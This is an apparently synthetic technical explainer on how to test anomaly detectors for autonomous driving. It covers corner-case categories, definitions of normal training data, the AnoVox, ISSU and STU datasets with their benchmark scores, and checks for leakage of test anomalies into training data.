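# Testing anomaly detectors for autonomous driving: controlled training and test data, and turning corner-case categories into concrete scenarios

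## What an anomaly detector is tested for

Anomaly detection in autonomous driving means noticing, from a vehicle's own sensor data, when something in the surroundings differs from what the vehicle's software learned to treat as ordinary. Self-driving cars interpret their surroundings largely with neural networks, programs that learn from recorded examples and usually sort what the sensors pick up into a fixed list of classes. Research often uses the list from Cityscapes, a 2016 collection of driving scenes from various cities. Its 19 classes include road, building, sky, person and car, but no animals. A network trained on Cityscapes for semantic segmentation, the labelling of every pixel in an image, still has to give a cow's pixels one of those 19 labels, and it may do so with high confidence. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) noted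 this weakness and left such cases to a future anomaly detector.

Any one driver rarely meets strange things on the road. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025), a doctoral dissertation from Karlsruhe, lists an escape from a zoo, a trailer carrying a tree and a stop sign on a billboard. A fleet meets such events more often as it grows, and because its cars all run the same software, they all have the same gaps. Bogdoll adds that an event that looks ordinary to a person can still be hard for the machine.

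This section distinguishes anomalies from corner cases, although much of the literature uses the terms interchangeably. An anomaly is something in the sensor data that departs from what the training data defines as normal. A corner case is a rare or unexpected driving situation, usually one that human experts have named and categorized. A corner case is not necessarily an anomaly for a given detector, which causes much of the difficulty in testing.

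### What goes in and what comes out

Most detectors use camera images. Others use lidar data, the three-dimensional point clouds produced by a laser scanner. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) calls lidar promising because it captures detailed geometry and copes well with changes of light. A few detectors use radar echoes or the tracks of other road users, meaning their positions over time. Of the 39 methods in Bogdoll's overview, 24 use camera images, four use lidar, three combine sensors, and eight look for unusual behaviour at a more abstract level.

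An anomaly detector outputs a score for how unusual its input is, and a threshold turns that score into an alarm. Methods differ in what they score. Many camera methods score every pixel, producing a map in which a strange object appears as a bright patch. For lidar, *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) describes a network that matches points to known classes and clusters the remaining points, treating each cluster as an unknown object. Bolte and colleagues compute one score between 0 and 1 for each video frame. Other methods score a vehicle's track. One detector of domain shifts (changes in the look of the whole input, such as fog or a new city) needs a batch of images before it can return a result.

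Detector papers give less space to what the car does with an alarm. Bolte and colleagues had two uses in mind. In the moving car, the detector would run beside the driving system as a redundant warning. In the laboratory, it would go through large amounts of recorded video and keep only the unusual parts for storage and retraining. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, give the more specific example of a car that could put more weight on lidar or radar when low sun blinds the camera. They also report that companies often call in a remote human assistant once the system detects a corner case. One score per frame is enough to call the assistant or pick clips from an archive, but steering around an object also requires its position.

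### How detectors arrive at a score

One large family of detectors uses the known classes of a segmentation network. For example, *RbA* (2022), short for "rejected by all", starts from a network trained on the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes and gives a high score to any region that fits none of the 19 classes. Many methods in this family also train on extra images with artificial anomalies, so their training includes some examples of the kind of thing the test will contain. The family has grown enough that *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) puts detectors built on one segmentation network, Mask2Former, in a separate category.

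Reconstruction methods compress an image into a short code, rebuild the image from it, and use the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. A network trained only on normal scenes is expected to rebuild a road well and a sofa on the road badly. This sometimes fails because a well-trained network can also rebuild things absent from its training data. Closely related methods, which surveys call generative, also measure how far the input lies from the training data.

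Prediction methods forecast the next frame from the preceding ones and compare the forecast with the frame the camera records. A car that swerves without warning produces a large difference.

Confidence methods measure how uncertain a network's output is. A common technique runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. The repeated passes make it slow. Feature-distance methods reduce the input to a list of numbers and measure how far that list is from the lists for normal scenes. This usually classifies the whole frame as normal or anomalous without locating the anomaly.

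These differences determine which anomalies a detector can find. In *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023) matched detection methods to anomaly types for detectors built on a world model, a network that compresses sensor data and predicts what will follow from the car's planned actions. They assigned reconstruction to domain shifts, strange objects and odd scenes; prediction to anomalous behaviour; and confidence and feature distance to domain shifts alone. Even a correct alarm doesn't always show what caused it. If the whole input looks unlike anything in training, the cause could be fog or an unknown object large enough to fill the view.

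### The 2019 definition and the corner-case levels

In an early attempt to define what such a detector should find, Bolte and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a corner case exists when a relevant object in a relevant location behaves in a way that a modern autonomous driving system cannot predict. All three conditions must hold. An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture may be unpredictable, but it rarely matters for driving. A pedestrian may behave erratically but be too far away to matter. They also argued that if the system can predict a situation, it will handle it, even if the situation alarms a passenger.

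The definition usefully ties the corner case to what a system can do, but the word "relevant" is its weak point. In their implementation, Bolte and colleagues counted only the eight Cityscapes classes of people and vehicles as relevant. The Cityscapes list has no animals, so a cow on the road would count as relevant only if the network mistook it for something in those eight classes, such as a car.

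Most later work uses categories instead. In 2020 Jasmin Breitenstein and colleagues sorted corner cases for cameras into five levels, ordered by how hard they should in theory be to detect. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) then gave example situations for each level. Florian Heidecker and colleagues extended the scheme to lidar and radar in 2021, grouped the levels into layers and added a method layer for failures of the software itself. The combined scheme looks like this.

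| Layer | Level | What belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Hardware | Faults in the sensor | Dead pixels after the camera has fallen down |
| Sensor | Physical | Outside conditions that spoil the measurement | The setting sun blinds the camera |
| Content | Domain | A change in the look of the whole input | Piles of snow along every street |
| Content | Object | A thing of an unknown kind | A bear in a residential street |
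| Content | Scene | Known things in an unusual place or number | A tree lying on the road after a storm |
| Temporal | Scenario | A pattern that shows only over several frames | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |
| Method | Input, model, deployment | Weaknesses in the training data, in the model, or in the fit between the data and the place of use | A class with too few training examples |

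The content layer covers corner cases that are visible in a single frame, and the temporal layer covers those that need several frames to recognize. The method layer covers weaknesses of the model rather than events on the road, so an ordinary pedestrian can belong there if the model handles pedestrians badly.

The other levels are defined from a driver's point of view and fit a trained detector only loosely. The scenario level, for instance, has three subtypes. Anomalous scenarios are new and dangerous. Novel scenarios, such as joining a motorway for the first time, are new and harmless. Risky scenarios, such as overtaking a cyclist, are dangerous but familiar from training, so they are not anomalies under the definition above. Bogdoll ran into this problem when he adopted the scheme and dropped the condition that a risky scenario must be familiar.

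Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to defining corner cases by example. Their main example is the traffic jam, which the scheme treats as an anomaly because it involves an unusual number of cars. They point out that jams are the normal case for the BMW and Daimler systems that let drivers take their attention off the road, because those systems operate only in traffic jams.

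### One cow, two detectors

Whether an object is unknown also depends on the detector's training data. A cow on a country road is unknown to a detector trained only on road scenes without animals. *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* (2018) created such a training set by removing every image with a "ground animal" from the training part of Vistas, a collection of street images, so that animals in road scenes could serve as the unknown objects in the test. The same cow is a known object for a detector that uses a network trained with COCO, a general-purpose image collection. COCO has 1,986 training images with cows, according to the count in *Beef Cattle Instance Segmentation Using Fully Convolutional Neural Network* (2018).

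The cow is an anomaly for the first detector and should get a high score. For the second it is a familiar object and should get a low score, unless the detector also takes account of place, since a cow on tarmac may still be unusual. A tester who has listed "cow" as an anomaly will wrongly record the second detector's low score as a miss.

"Unknown" can mean absent from the training data or absent from the list of classes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a widely used benchmark, counts as an anomaly any object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. Under that rule, a cow is an anomaly for every network trained on Cityscapes classes, but a car in a new colour is not. Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues (2024) observe in *AnoVox* that training sets typically do contain common test anomalies such as dogs, only without labels, and a detector that learns from raw images will learn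 these along with everything else. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) classes things on the road as obstacles if they also occur in the training data, and as anomalies only if they don't.

Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, a case stops being a corner case as soon as examples of it enter the training set. A list of anomalies can therefore be valid for detectors that share the same training data, but not for all detectors.

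### Three requirements for a fair test

In their 2023 paper on world models, Bogdoll and colleagues turned this dependence on training data into three conditions:

1. The tester needs full control over both the training data and the evaluation data.
2. The training data must not contain anomalies.
3. People must define the anomalies for the evaluation, and these must agree with the normality that the training data define; that is, they must really fall outside it.

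The paper introduces these as assumptions and argues for them without an experiment. Real driving data collected on a large scale will contain anomalies that nobody has marked. These may do limited harm to a detector that learns only from labelled classes, but methods that learn without labels pick up every pattern in the data, which may include the patterns the tester has chosen as anomalies.

The third condition relies on human judgement, despite the earlier objections to human-made categories, because somebody has to put the cow on the road and mark where it is before the detector can be scored. Whoever chooses the anomaly must look at the training data first.

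The first condition is the most demanding of the three, and arguably stricter than the other two require. A tester who knew everything in a training set could meet those two without controlling how the set was made. In practice nobody knows everything in a million road images, so Bogdoll and colleagues conclude that the data must come from a controlled environment, and they propose a simulator. They also want every detector in a comparison to learn from the same prescribed training set. Detectors with different training sets have different normalities, so a difference in their results could come from the data as easily as from the method.

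### The usual test anomalies

Tests cover only a few of the levels in the table. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, most benchmarks define their anomalies as unknown objects, domain shifts or abnormal behaviour, which correspond roughly to the object, domain and scenario levels. Benchmarks also favour anomalies that are visible in a single frame. *AnoVox* presents a benchmark with both single-frame and temporal anomalies and compares it with 22 earlier datasets, of which 19 contain only single-frame anomalies and three contain only temporal ones.

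The scene level fits awkwardly among these types. A tree lying on the road is a known object in the wrong place. Schmidt and colleagues argue that it behaves like an unknown object if the model's recognition of a tree depends on where the tree is, and that otherwise the detector has nothing to find.

After choosing a type of corner case, the tester still needs a concrete scenario, complete enough to run in a simulator or stage on a track. Bogdoll and colleagues describe turning the broad categories into such scenarios as hard to do in large numbers. The parked-trailer example shows why. Breitenstein and colleagues wrote their examples almost as stage directions for people who want to record corner cases. In this one, which is among the more detailed, a large construction trailer is on the right of a street, and a previously hidden person steps onto the road in front of it. The description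 doesn't specify the car's speed, its distance from the trailer or when the person starts to walk.

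## Defining normal driving and fixing the training set

Whether a person stepping out from behind a trailer is an anomaly depends on what the detector's training data shows people doing. Before choosing any anomaly, a tester must therefore write down what counts as normal driving and produce training data that fits that description. Most benchmarks don't define normal driving. Bogdoll and colleagues criticize this in *AnoVox* and add that it is most problematic for detectors that learn without labels.

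Researchers have proposed defining normal driving by listing classes of objects, by listing recording conditions, or by using the probability distribution of the training data.

### A list of classes

The usual definition of an anomaly is anything that belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer et al., 2023) surveys 16 datasets and finds that several otherwise dissimilar ones rely on this list. Dataset creators often use it to decide which road images from the web count as unusual, and they typically pick objects outside it when they place objects on a real road or paste them into existing images. The Fishyscapes benchmark, which reuses an older collection of small road hazards, excludes the sequences in which the hazard is a child or a bicycle because Cityscapes has classes for both.

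The Cityscapes class list is still the default because it is short and public, it comes with thousands of labelled images, and annotators can apply it quickly. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains its detector on Cityscapes and its 19 classes unless otherwise stated.

But the list covers only one aspect of driving. It has no entry for weather, time of day, camera or speed, and a car driving backwards down a motorway still counts as a "car". Bogdoll and colleagues also object that the list may not correspond to anything in a detector's training data. Even where it does, they argue, the detector needs labelled data to learn the classes, so a detector that learns from raw video never uses the list.

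The list also works poorly in other countries. Laskar, Vojir and colleagues (2025) applied it to Indian roads when they built the ISSU dataset, described in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*. Cityscapes has no class for auto-rickshaws, so under the strict rule every auto-rickshaw in India is an anomaly. Laskar and colleagues instead marked auto-rickshaws and roadside banners "void", so the scoring program ignores those pixels. They also counted drivable ground beside the road as road, because Indian roads often have no clear edge, and counted traffic cones as anomalies rather than traffic signs.

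Established class lists also differ. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) ran camera detectors on their own road data and got more false alarms than the same kind of detector produces on camera benchmarks. They attribute this partly to labelling conventions. Parking areas and the backs of traffic signs have no label in Cityscapes, but they count as known in SemanticKITTI, the lidar dataset whose classes STU follows.

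### A list of recording conditions

AnoVox defines normal driving by how the training data was generated instead of by a list of classes. The data comes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and the definition covers the recording vehicle (the "ego" vehicle), the static surroundings and the other road users.

| Part | What it fixes | Entry in AnoVox |
|---|---|---|
| Ego | Vehicle | Lincoln MKZ 2020 |
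| Ego | Sensors | One of four set-ups: mono, stereo, multi, surround |
| Ego | Driving style | CARLA's "behavior agent" |
| Domain | Area | CARLA's Towns 01 to 07 and 10HD |
| Domain | Weather and time of day | Noon: clear, cloudy, wet, wet and cloudy, soft rain, hard rain. Sunset: the same six, plus medium rain |
| Physical entities | Traffic participants | Vehicles and walkers from CARLA's object library |
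| Physical entities | Vehicle behaviour | CARLA's Traffic Manager autopilot |
| Physical entities | Pedestrian behaviour | CARLA's "AI Walker" |

Bogdoll and colleagues include the ego vehicle's sensors and driving style in their definition of normal surroundings. They include the sensors because a different camera changes the look of everything it records, and the driving style because what changes from one frame to the next depends heavily on what the car does. For example, the whole scene moves differently when the car brakes.

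A tester can use the table to identify many anomalies. For example, it has no entry for night, fog or snow, so a foggy street is a domain shift. However, the table lists 13 weather presets, while the paper's text gives the number as 14, and medium rain appears only at sunset. Under a strict reading, medium rain at noon would be a domain shift, which is presumably unintended.

A subtler weakness is that some entries name a program instead of describing behaviour. "Traffic Manager autopilot" covers whatever that program does in traffic. The benchmark's only type of temporal anomaly is a vehicle ahead that brakes suddenly, so hard braking must not occur in training. Bogdoll and colleagues therefore had to go through the generated training data and remove scenarios in which other vehicles slowed down sharply.

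In the test data, an object lying on the simulated road causes a traffic jam that keeps the test car from reaching the anomaly, so the software reroutes other vehicles around the blocked lane. But a rerouted vehicle switches from the autopilot to a different driving program, which traffic in the training data never uses. This side effect would have been easy to miss without a written definition of normal driving. The rerouted vehicles get their own labels so that the scoring can leave them out.

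AnoVox has 245,600 frames, the most of any dataset in the paper's comparison. The next largest, GTACrash, has 154,400. AnoVox's frames take up more than 1.3 terabytes and come from 1,117 scenarios with the mono set-up, 76 with stereo and 35 with multi, each lasting 20 seconds at ten frames a second. Each of the eight towns has normal training data, test data with single-frame anomalies and test data with temporal anomalies.

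### A probability distribution

Schmidt and colleagues need neither a list of objects nor a list of conditions. They define a corner case as a new observation that has almost no probability under the training data:

$$P_{D_O}(\tilde{x}_O, \tilde{y}) \approx 0$$

The set $\Omega$ contains every situation that could happen on a road, and $x_T$ is one of them. The car observes $x_T$ only through a sensor $S$, which turns the situation into a measurement $x_O = S(x_T)$. The measurement has $d$ positions with $f$ numbers at each. For a colour image, $d$ is height times width and $f$ is 3, so an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has about 2.1 million positions.

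Each measurement has a label $y$, such as a map that gives the class of every pixel, from a set of possible labels $\mathbb{L}$. $D_O$ is the collection of measurements and labels from training, and $P_{D_O}$ is the distribution they follow. A tilde marks a new measurement or label. The formula describes a new measurement and label whose combination is practically absent from the training data.

The paper goes on to split corner cases in two, using marginal distributions. $P_{D_O,Y}$ is the probability of a label regardless of the image, and $P_{D_O,X}$ is the probability of an image regardless of its label. A semantic corner case meets three conditions:

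$$P_{D_O,Y}(\tilde{y}) \approx 0, \quad P_{D_O,X}(\tilde{x}_{\bar{d},O}) \approx 0, \quad P_{D_O,X}(\tilde{x}_{d,O}) > 0$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is only part of the whole image $d$. An example is a cow on a familiar street. The label "cow" never occurs in training, and the patch showing the cow resembles no training patch, but the image as a whole still looks like the streets the detector was trained on.

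A co-variate corner case is the reverse:

$$P_{D_O,X}(\tilde{x}_O) \approx 0 \quad \text{and} \quad P_{D_O,Y}(\tilde{y}) > 0$$

The whole input looks new, but the labels are familiar. Fog over an ordinary street is the standard example. The two types correspond roughly to unknown objects and domain shifts.

This definition ties normality directly to the training data, which neither list does, but its formulas have gaps. A cow in fog satisfies the general definition but neither of the special ones, because the semantic type requires a familiar overall picture and the co-variate type requires a familiar label. Schmidt and colleagues do test such combinations, so the omission is only in the formulas. They also want the semantic type to include unfamiliar versions of known categories, but a bizarre truck still has the label "truck", whose probability is well above zero, so it fails the first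 condition.

A more practical difficulty is that the definition doesn't say how to estimate an image's probability or how small that probability must be to count as "≈ 0". Taken literally, the distribution of a finite set of images gives zero probability to every image that isn't an exact copy of one of them, so every new image would be a corner case. Testers therefore need a method that also gives probability to similar images. For their own detector, Schmidt and colleagues tried measuring the distance to the nearest training examples and fitting a mixture of bell-shaped curves. Two testers who used the same training set but different methods could easily disagree about whether the same foggy street is a corner case.

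The formulas also don't account for time, because they apply to single samples, and the paper leaves behaviour over several frames to future work. AnoVox's table at least has lines for how cars and pedestrians move.

### The traffic jam under each definition

The definitions differ so much that a traffic jam is an anomaly on the experts' list but everyday driving for the BMW and Daimler systems.

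Under the class list, a traffic jam is always normal, because cars are on the list and it sets no limit on their number. AnoVox's table has no entry for traffic density, so it doesn't settle whether a jam is normal. Under the distributional definition, the answer depends on the training set, since a jam has a low probability in data from quiet suburban streets but a high one in data recorded only in jams.

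That last answer is the one a tester needs, because a detector built for traffic jams should not flag a jam as an anomaly. It is also the hardest to obtain, because someone must first estimate the distribution. A tester with a simulator will find it easier to add a line for traffic density to the table and generate the data again.

### Why every detector needs the same training set

If two detectors learn normal driving from different data, a single set of test labels may not be correct for both. Suppose one detector is trained only on dry roads and another on AnoVox's full range of weather, and both are tested on an image of a wet road with a sofa on it. The first detector flags the entire image as anomalous. This is correct given its training data, which included no rain. But the test labels mark only the sofa, so the scoring program counts every other alarm as false. Labelling the whole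 image as anomalous would instead lower the second detector's score, even though it correctly treats the wet road as normal.

In their 2023 paper on world models, Bogdoll and colleagues therefore called for one prescribed training set. Detectors typically did not share one, they wrote, which made a true comparison impossible. AnoVox follows this rule by training one camera detector and one lidar detector on the same 2,975 normal frames, a number taken from Cityscapes. It excludes methods that need example anomalies for training.

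Requiring all detectors to use the same training set does not make their training fully comparable, because many start from networks that other people trained on far larger image collections. Delić and colleagues keep two such pretrained networks frozen and train only a comparatively small part on top, so "trained on Cityscapes" describes only the last stage of training.

### What a simulator controls, and what it costs

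AnoVox argues that only simulation can provide a well-defined normality with matching training data. The reason, as in the 2023 paper, is that huge unlabelled recordings of real traffic are bound to contain some unnoticed anomalies. A simulator contains only what its operators load into it, and they can generate as much data as they like.

Simulation also avoids a problem with composite images. Pasting a photographed cow into a photographed street leaves visual differences between the cow and its background, and a detector may react to those differences instead of to the cow. AnoVox avoids them by rendering the anomalies and the normal scenes in the same engine. Bogdoll and colleagues also store each scenario as a description file, so another laboratory can regenerate the data without transferring hundreds of gigabytes.

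The drawback is the gap between simulation and reality, which Bogdoll and colleagues list among AnoVox's limitations. Others go further in their criticism. Laskar and colleagues write that researchers rarely use StreetHazards, an earlier benchmark built in CARLA, because its images look too unrealistic. Nekrasov and colleagues criticize the simulated sensors and the sizes of the objects. AnoVox has no radar data because its makers consider CARLA's simulated radar too crude to help.

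A car maker's detector has been trained on real images, so every simulated frame is a domain shift for it. Testing it fairly in AnoVox requires retraining it on AnoVox's normal data, which produces a different detector. The test therefore measures the method, not the trained network that will go on the road. AnoVox reports scores for detectors both trained and tested in simulation, and these scores do not show whether a ranking of methods would hold on real streets. AnoVox suggests restyling the simulated images to look more real as future work.

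Real recordings do allow some control. The simplest method is to remove every image that contains a chosen class from a labelled dataset. BDD-Anomaly does this with motorcycles, bicycles and trains, and Vistas-NP does it with people. This gives a known training set and known anomalies with little effort. However, a detector trained on Vistas-NP has seen no labelled pedestrians, so it would be unsuitable for use in a car. ISSU and STU are more serious attempts at such control.

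### ISSU: a training set from Indian roads

ISSU is built from existing collections of Indian street images with labels for 30 classes. According to the supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, annotators split the images by looking for any with an unusual object, such as an animal, a pile of stones or a road barricade, that lay within two metres of the road and could damage a vehicle or force it to swerve. Those images became the test set, and the rest became the training set. Seven annotators worked on the labels for two months.

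The result is 3,436 training images, 762 validation images and 980 test images. A second test set comes from 103 video clips recorded with a consumer dashcam, and 1,140 of its 21,118 frames have labels. The dashcam's picture quality is lower than that of the cameras that recorded the training images.

This split of real-road images is controlled, though less tightly than in a simulator. An animal standing three metres from the road doesn't meet the annotators' rule, so its image can stay in the training set with the animal marked void. The team also couldn't choose the weather, and it left out the available snow images because none showed an anomaly.

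Laskar and colleagues trained the same detectors once on ISSU's training set (in-domain) and once on Cityscapes (cross-domain), then ran both versions on the same Indian test images. The table gives two scores, in per cent, for the 980 test images. Average precision (AP) measures how well a detector ranks anomalous pixels above normal ones. Higher is better, and guessing would give about 2.4 here. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, so lower is better. The SAFe row comes from Delić and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with their newer detector.

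| Detector | AP, trained on ISSU | AP, trained on Cityscapes | FPR95, trained on ISSU | FPR95, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 20.3 | 11.4 | 39.4 | 73.7 |
| RbA | 75.7 | 43.3 | 73.4 | 97.3 |
| RbA, with artificial anomalies in training | 79.1 | 56.4 | 3.9 | 80.7 |
| EAM, with artificial anomalies | 76.8 | 54.5 | 4.2 | 95.4 |
| UNO, with artificial anomalies | 71.4 | 55.5 | 3.0 | 92.9 |
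| Mask2Anomaly, with artificial anomalies | 32.0 | 37.5 | 66.9 | 79.8 |
| SAFe | 58.8 | 32.1 | 17.7 | 16.9 |

RbA without artificial anomalies loses 32 points of average precision when only the training set changes. Changing the method can have a much smaller effect. When RbA, EAM and a detector called Pebal are all trained on ISSU without artificial anomalies, they score 75.7, 77.1 and 69.9, a spread of about 7 points.

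Comparing detectors trained on different datasets can mislead. RbA beats Pebal when both are trained on Cityscapes and when both are trained on ISSU. But if one paper reported Pebal trained on ISSU, at 69.9, and another reported RbA trained on Cityscapes, at 43.3, Pebal would look far better.

The false-alarm figures change even more. RbA with artificial anomalies goes from flagging 4% of normal pixels to flagging 81% in the Cityscapes version. According to the supplement, that version can still catch about 80% of the anomalous pixels while flagging no more than 15% of the normal ones. But some of the remaining anomalies are hard to detect, and to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, the threshold has to drop so far that the detector flags most of the street.

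Part of the explanation is that ordinary Indian traffic is new to a detector trained on Cityscapes. The same version of RbA also gets worse at labelling the known classes, with its mean overlap with the correct regions falling from 72.9% to 57.5%. When Laskar and colleagues count only pixels on the road surface, which looks much the same in both countries, PixOOD's average precision barely changes, from 93.1 to 92.3. EAM with artificial anomalies still drops from 95.6 to 61.4 on those pixels.

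The paper describes a significant drop for all methods, but its results include exceptions. When trained on Cityscapes, Mask2Anomaly gains 5 points of average precision, and UNO gains almost 7 on the dashcam clips, from 30.4 to 37.2. SAFe loses nearly half its average precision on the 980 images, while its false-alarm rate barely changes. Because the effect varies this much, a tester can't correct for training on a different dataset by subtracting a fixed number of points.

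Although only the training set changes, the two sets differ in country, traffic density, weather, camera and the exact boundaries of some classes. The experiment measures the combined effect of these differences and can't separate them.

ISSU also shows that including a condition in the training set doesn't guarantee that a detector treats it as normal. About a fifth of the training images (746) show low light, rain or fog. Such scenes are normal for a detector trained on ISSU, whether normal is defined by the conditions list or by the distribution. Yet RbA without artificial anomalies has a false-alarm rate of 5.6% on the daytime test images and 97.4% on the low-light ones. There are only 132 low-light test images, so a few hard anomalies could strongly affect the low-light rate. Even so, what the detector learned as normal clearly differed from the written definition.

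### STU: choosing anomalies to fit the training data

ISSU was made by sorting existing images, whereas Nekrasov and colleagues first studied the training data and then went out to record anomalies that were not in it.

STU is a lidar dataset recorded from a vehicle with eight cameras and a 128-beam laser scanner. Its known classes come from SemanticKITTI, which also has a leftover class, "other-object", for things like benches and advertising posts. A detector may have learned from these objects even though they have no specific label. The team therefore reviewed the leftover objects, along with two similar classes in another large dataset, nuScenes, and chose test objects that would not overlap with them, including chairs, ladders, stuffed animals, umbrellas and yoga mats. Some overlap remains in the descriptions, since pots and bins appear among both the leftover objects and the test objects.

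Four people staged the anomalies on a quiet road. Two watched for traffic, one placed the objects and one drove at no more than 50 kilometres an hour. If a vehicle approached, they stopped recording and cleared the road. They made 68 of the 70 anomaly sequences this way and recorded the other two in ordinary traffic, where they came across objects such as a bucket on a highway. The validation set has 19 sequences, and the test set has the other 51, whose labels are private.

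Two further sequences contain no anomalies, one for training and one for checking performance on normal scenes. STU includes them because SemanticKITTI was recorded with a different scanner, which has 64 beams, and on different streets. A detector trained only on SemanticKITTI would have to handle STU's anomalies and an unfamiliar sensor at the same time.

Nekrasov and colleagues trained a lidar segmentation network once on SemanticKITTI alone and once on SemanticKITTI together with their own normal sequence and a set of mostly rural drives from a similar vehicle. With the extra data, panoptic quality, which combines how many objects a network finds with how accurately it outlines them, rose from 42.8 to 52.7 on STU's normal scenes and fell from 61.9 to 60.7 on SemanticKITTI. The gain of about ten points on STU suggests that the gap between the datasets had substantially lowered the network's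 score there, though Nekrasov and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the gap is small.

The borrowed training data also limits the range of the test. STU has labels for anomalies up to 150 metres away, but SemanticKITTI's labels stop at 50 metres, so the evaluation leaves out anomalies beyond that distance.

Later work can quickly depart from a prescribed training set. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) pooled the two anomaly-free sequences, then used every fifth scan to choose the model (227 scans) and the rest for training (904). The scanner makes ten scans a second, so nearly every scan used to choose the model closely resembles one in the training data, which makes these scans a weaker check than scans from a separate drive.

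The training data also complicates the paper's main result. On STU's validation set, ReinSeg reaches an average precision of 35.7, compared with 27.5 for LIDO, the lidar detector it builds on. Zhang and colleagues attribute 5.65 points of the gain to the camera images they added. The other 2.5 points or so, nearly a third of the gain, come from retraining the lidar part, partly on STU's own scans.

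The two sequences together have 1,131 scans, or just under two minutes of driving. ISSU's training set is broader, but it also has only a few thousand images, and people had to inspect them. Both datasets show that testers can match anomalies to a known training set using data from real roads, so the claim that this requires a simulator is too strong for small, labelled sets. Neither project offers an alternative for the huge unlabelled recordings that AnoVox is concerned with, because both rely on people inspecting the data to control what it contains.

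## Checking that test anomalies are absent from the training data

ISSU's annotators could check a few thousand training images by eye, but most detectors have learned from far more. Leakage means that test anomalies, or things very like them, appear anywhere in that training data, whether in the road images, the extra images that teach a detector what to flag, or the web photographs used to pretrain a network.

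Leakage can raise or lower a detector's score. A detector that learned cows as part of the ordinary scenery will ignore the cow in the test and lose points. If it instead learned to flag cows, it will find the cow easily, and its score will wrongly suggest that it can spot unknown objects. Unexpectedly low scores therefore deserve an audit as much as unexpectedly high ones.

### Unlabelled anomalies in large recordings

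The larger an unlabelled driving dataset is, the more likely it is to contain anomalies. If one frame in 100,000 contains an anomaly, a training set of 2,975 frames, the size of AnoVox's, has about a 3% chance of containing at least one anomalous frame. A set of ten million frames would contain 100 on average, and almost certainly at least one.

The rate is only an assumption, and anomalous frames come in runs. At ten frames a second, a sofa that stays in view for five seconds fills 50 frames, so those 100 frames might show just two sofas. The rate also depends on what counts as an anomaly. CODA, a group of benchmarks from 2022, collects unusual objects found in existing driving recordings. According to the 2023 dataset survey by Bogdoll and colleagues, 1,057 of its images come from ONCE, a recording of about a million scenes. That is roughly one per thousand scenes, a hundred times the assumed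 rate. But CODA's objects appear fairly often on roads, as Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *OoDIS*, a benchmark for finding individual anomalous objects.

A tester can use CODA's search method to find anomalies in a training set and delete them. CODA grouped the lidar points of ONCE into clusters, mapped the clusters onto the camera image and discarded every cluster that an object detector could classify. People then checked the rest. The search will miss anything that the object detector confidently mistakes for something else. In one AnoVox scene, a lidar network made this kind of mistake when it labelled most of a cow as a car.

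Checking a random sample of the training data can miss thousands of anomalous frames. If people look at 10,000 random frames out of ten million and find no anomalies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), or about 3,000 frames in the full set.

It is less clear how much harm these frames do. A hundred frames in ten million may be too few for a network to learn anything about sofas. Bogdoll and colleagues raise the problem in *AnoVox* but don't measure how many such frames a detector can be trained on before it starts to treat the anomalies as normal.

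### Objects that are in the images but not in the labels

A small, carefully labelled training set can also contain objects used as test anomalies, such as dogs, which annotators leave unlabelled or mark "void". The training program skips those pixels when it computes the network's error, but the network still processes the dog along with the pavement around it.

Some methods use these regions on purpose. Schmidt and colleagues describe three of them. ContMAV trains on void objects to recognize unknown classes later, and the other two learn to find unknown objects by treating unlabelled regions as examples of them. Standard training for REAL, the lidar detector in AnoVox, also includes scenes with unknown objects, and without those scenes the detector produced no useful scores.

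Some benchmarks also take their anomalies from leftover labels. CODA-KITTI has 309 images from the older driving dataset KITTI, and its anomalies were found by going through uncommon labels such as "misc". KITTI's labelled images therefore include the test images, and the tester has to remove them before training a detector on the rest.

When a test anomaly also appears in the training data, the usual symptom is that one kind of object scores low while the others score high. A simple but tedious way to check is to crop the unlabelled and void regions from the training images and look at them. STU did something similar when it reviewed SemanticKITTI's leftover class before choosing its test objects.

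Removing every image that shows a chosen class is safer, but similar-looking objects can remain in the training data. BDD-Anomaly excludes trains from training but keeps buses, which look similar. Vistas-NP instead excludes people, a class chosen to avoid this resemblance.

### The same objects in the training and test splits

Lost and Found, a 2016 dataset from the Stuttgart area, has 112 stereo videos with small hazards on the road. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* counts 37 kinds of obstacle in it (the 2023 survey by Bogdoll and colleagues counts 42). Of the 37, 26 appear in both the training and the test data, and nine appear only in the test data. A detector trained on Lost and Found's own training images has therefore already seen 26 of the 35 kinds of obstacle in the test data.

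That overlap does no harm when a detector is trained only on Cityscapes, but the test also counts children and bicycles as obstacles, so the scoring program records a miss when the detector correctly recognizes a child as a person. LostAndFound-NoKnown, like Fishyscapes, leaves out the sequences with children and bicycles. It has 1,043 test images, compared with 1,203 in the original download. Children and bicycles are among the nine kinds of obstacle that appear only in the test data, so at most seven kinds would be new to a detector trained on both Cityscapes and LostAndFound.

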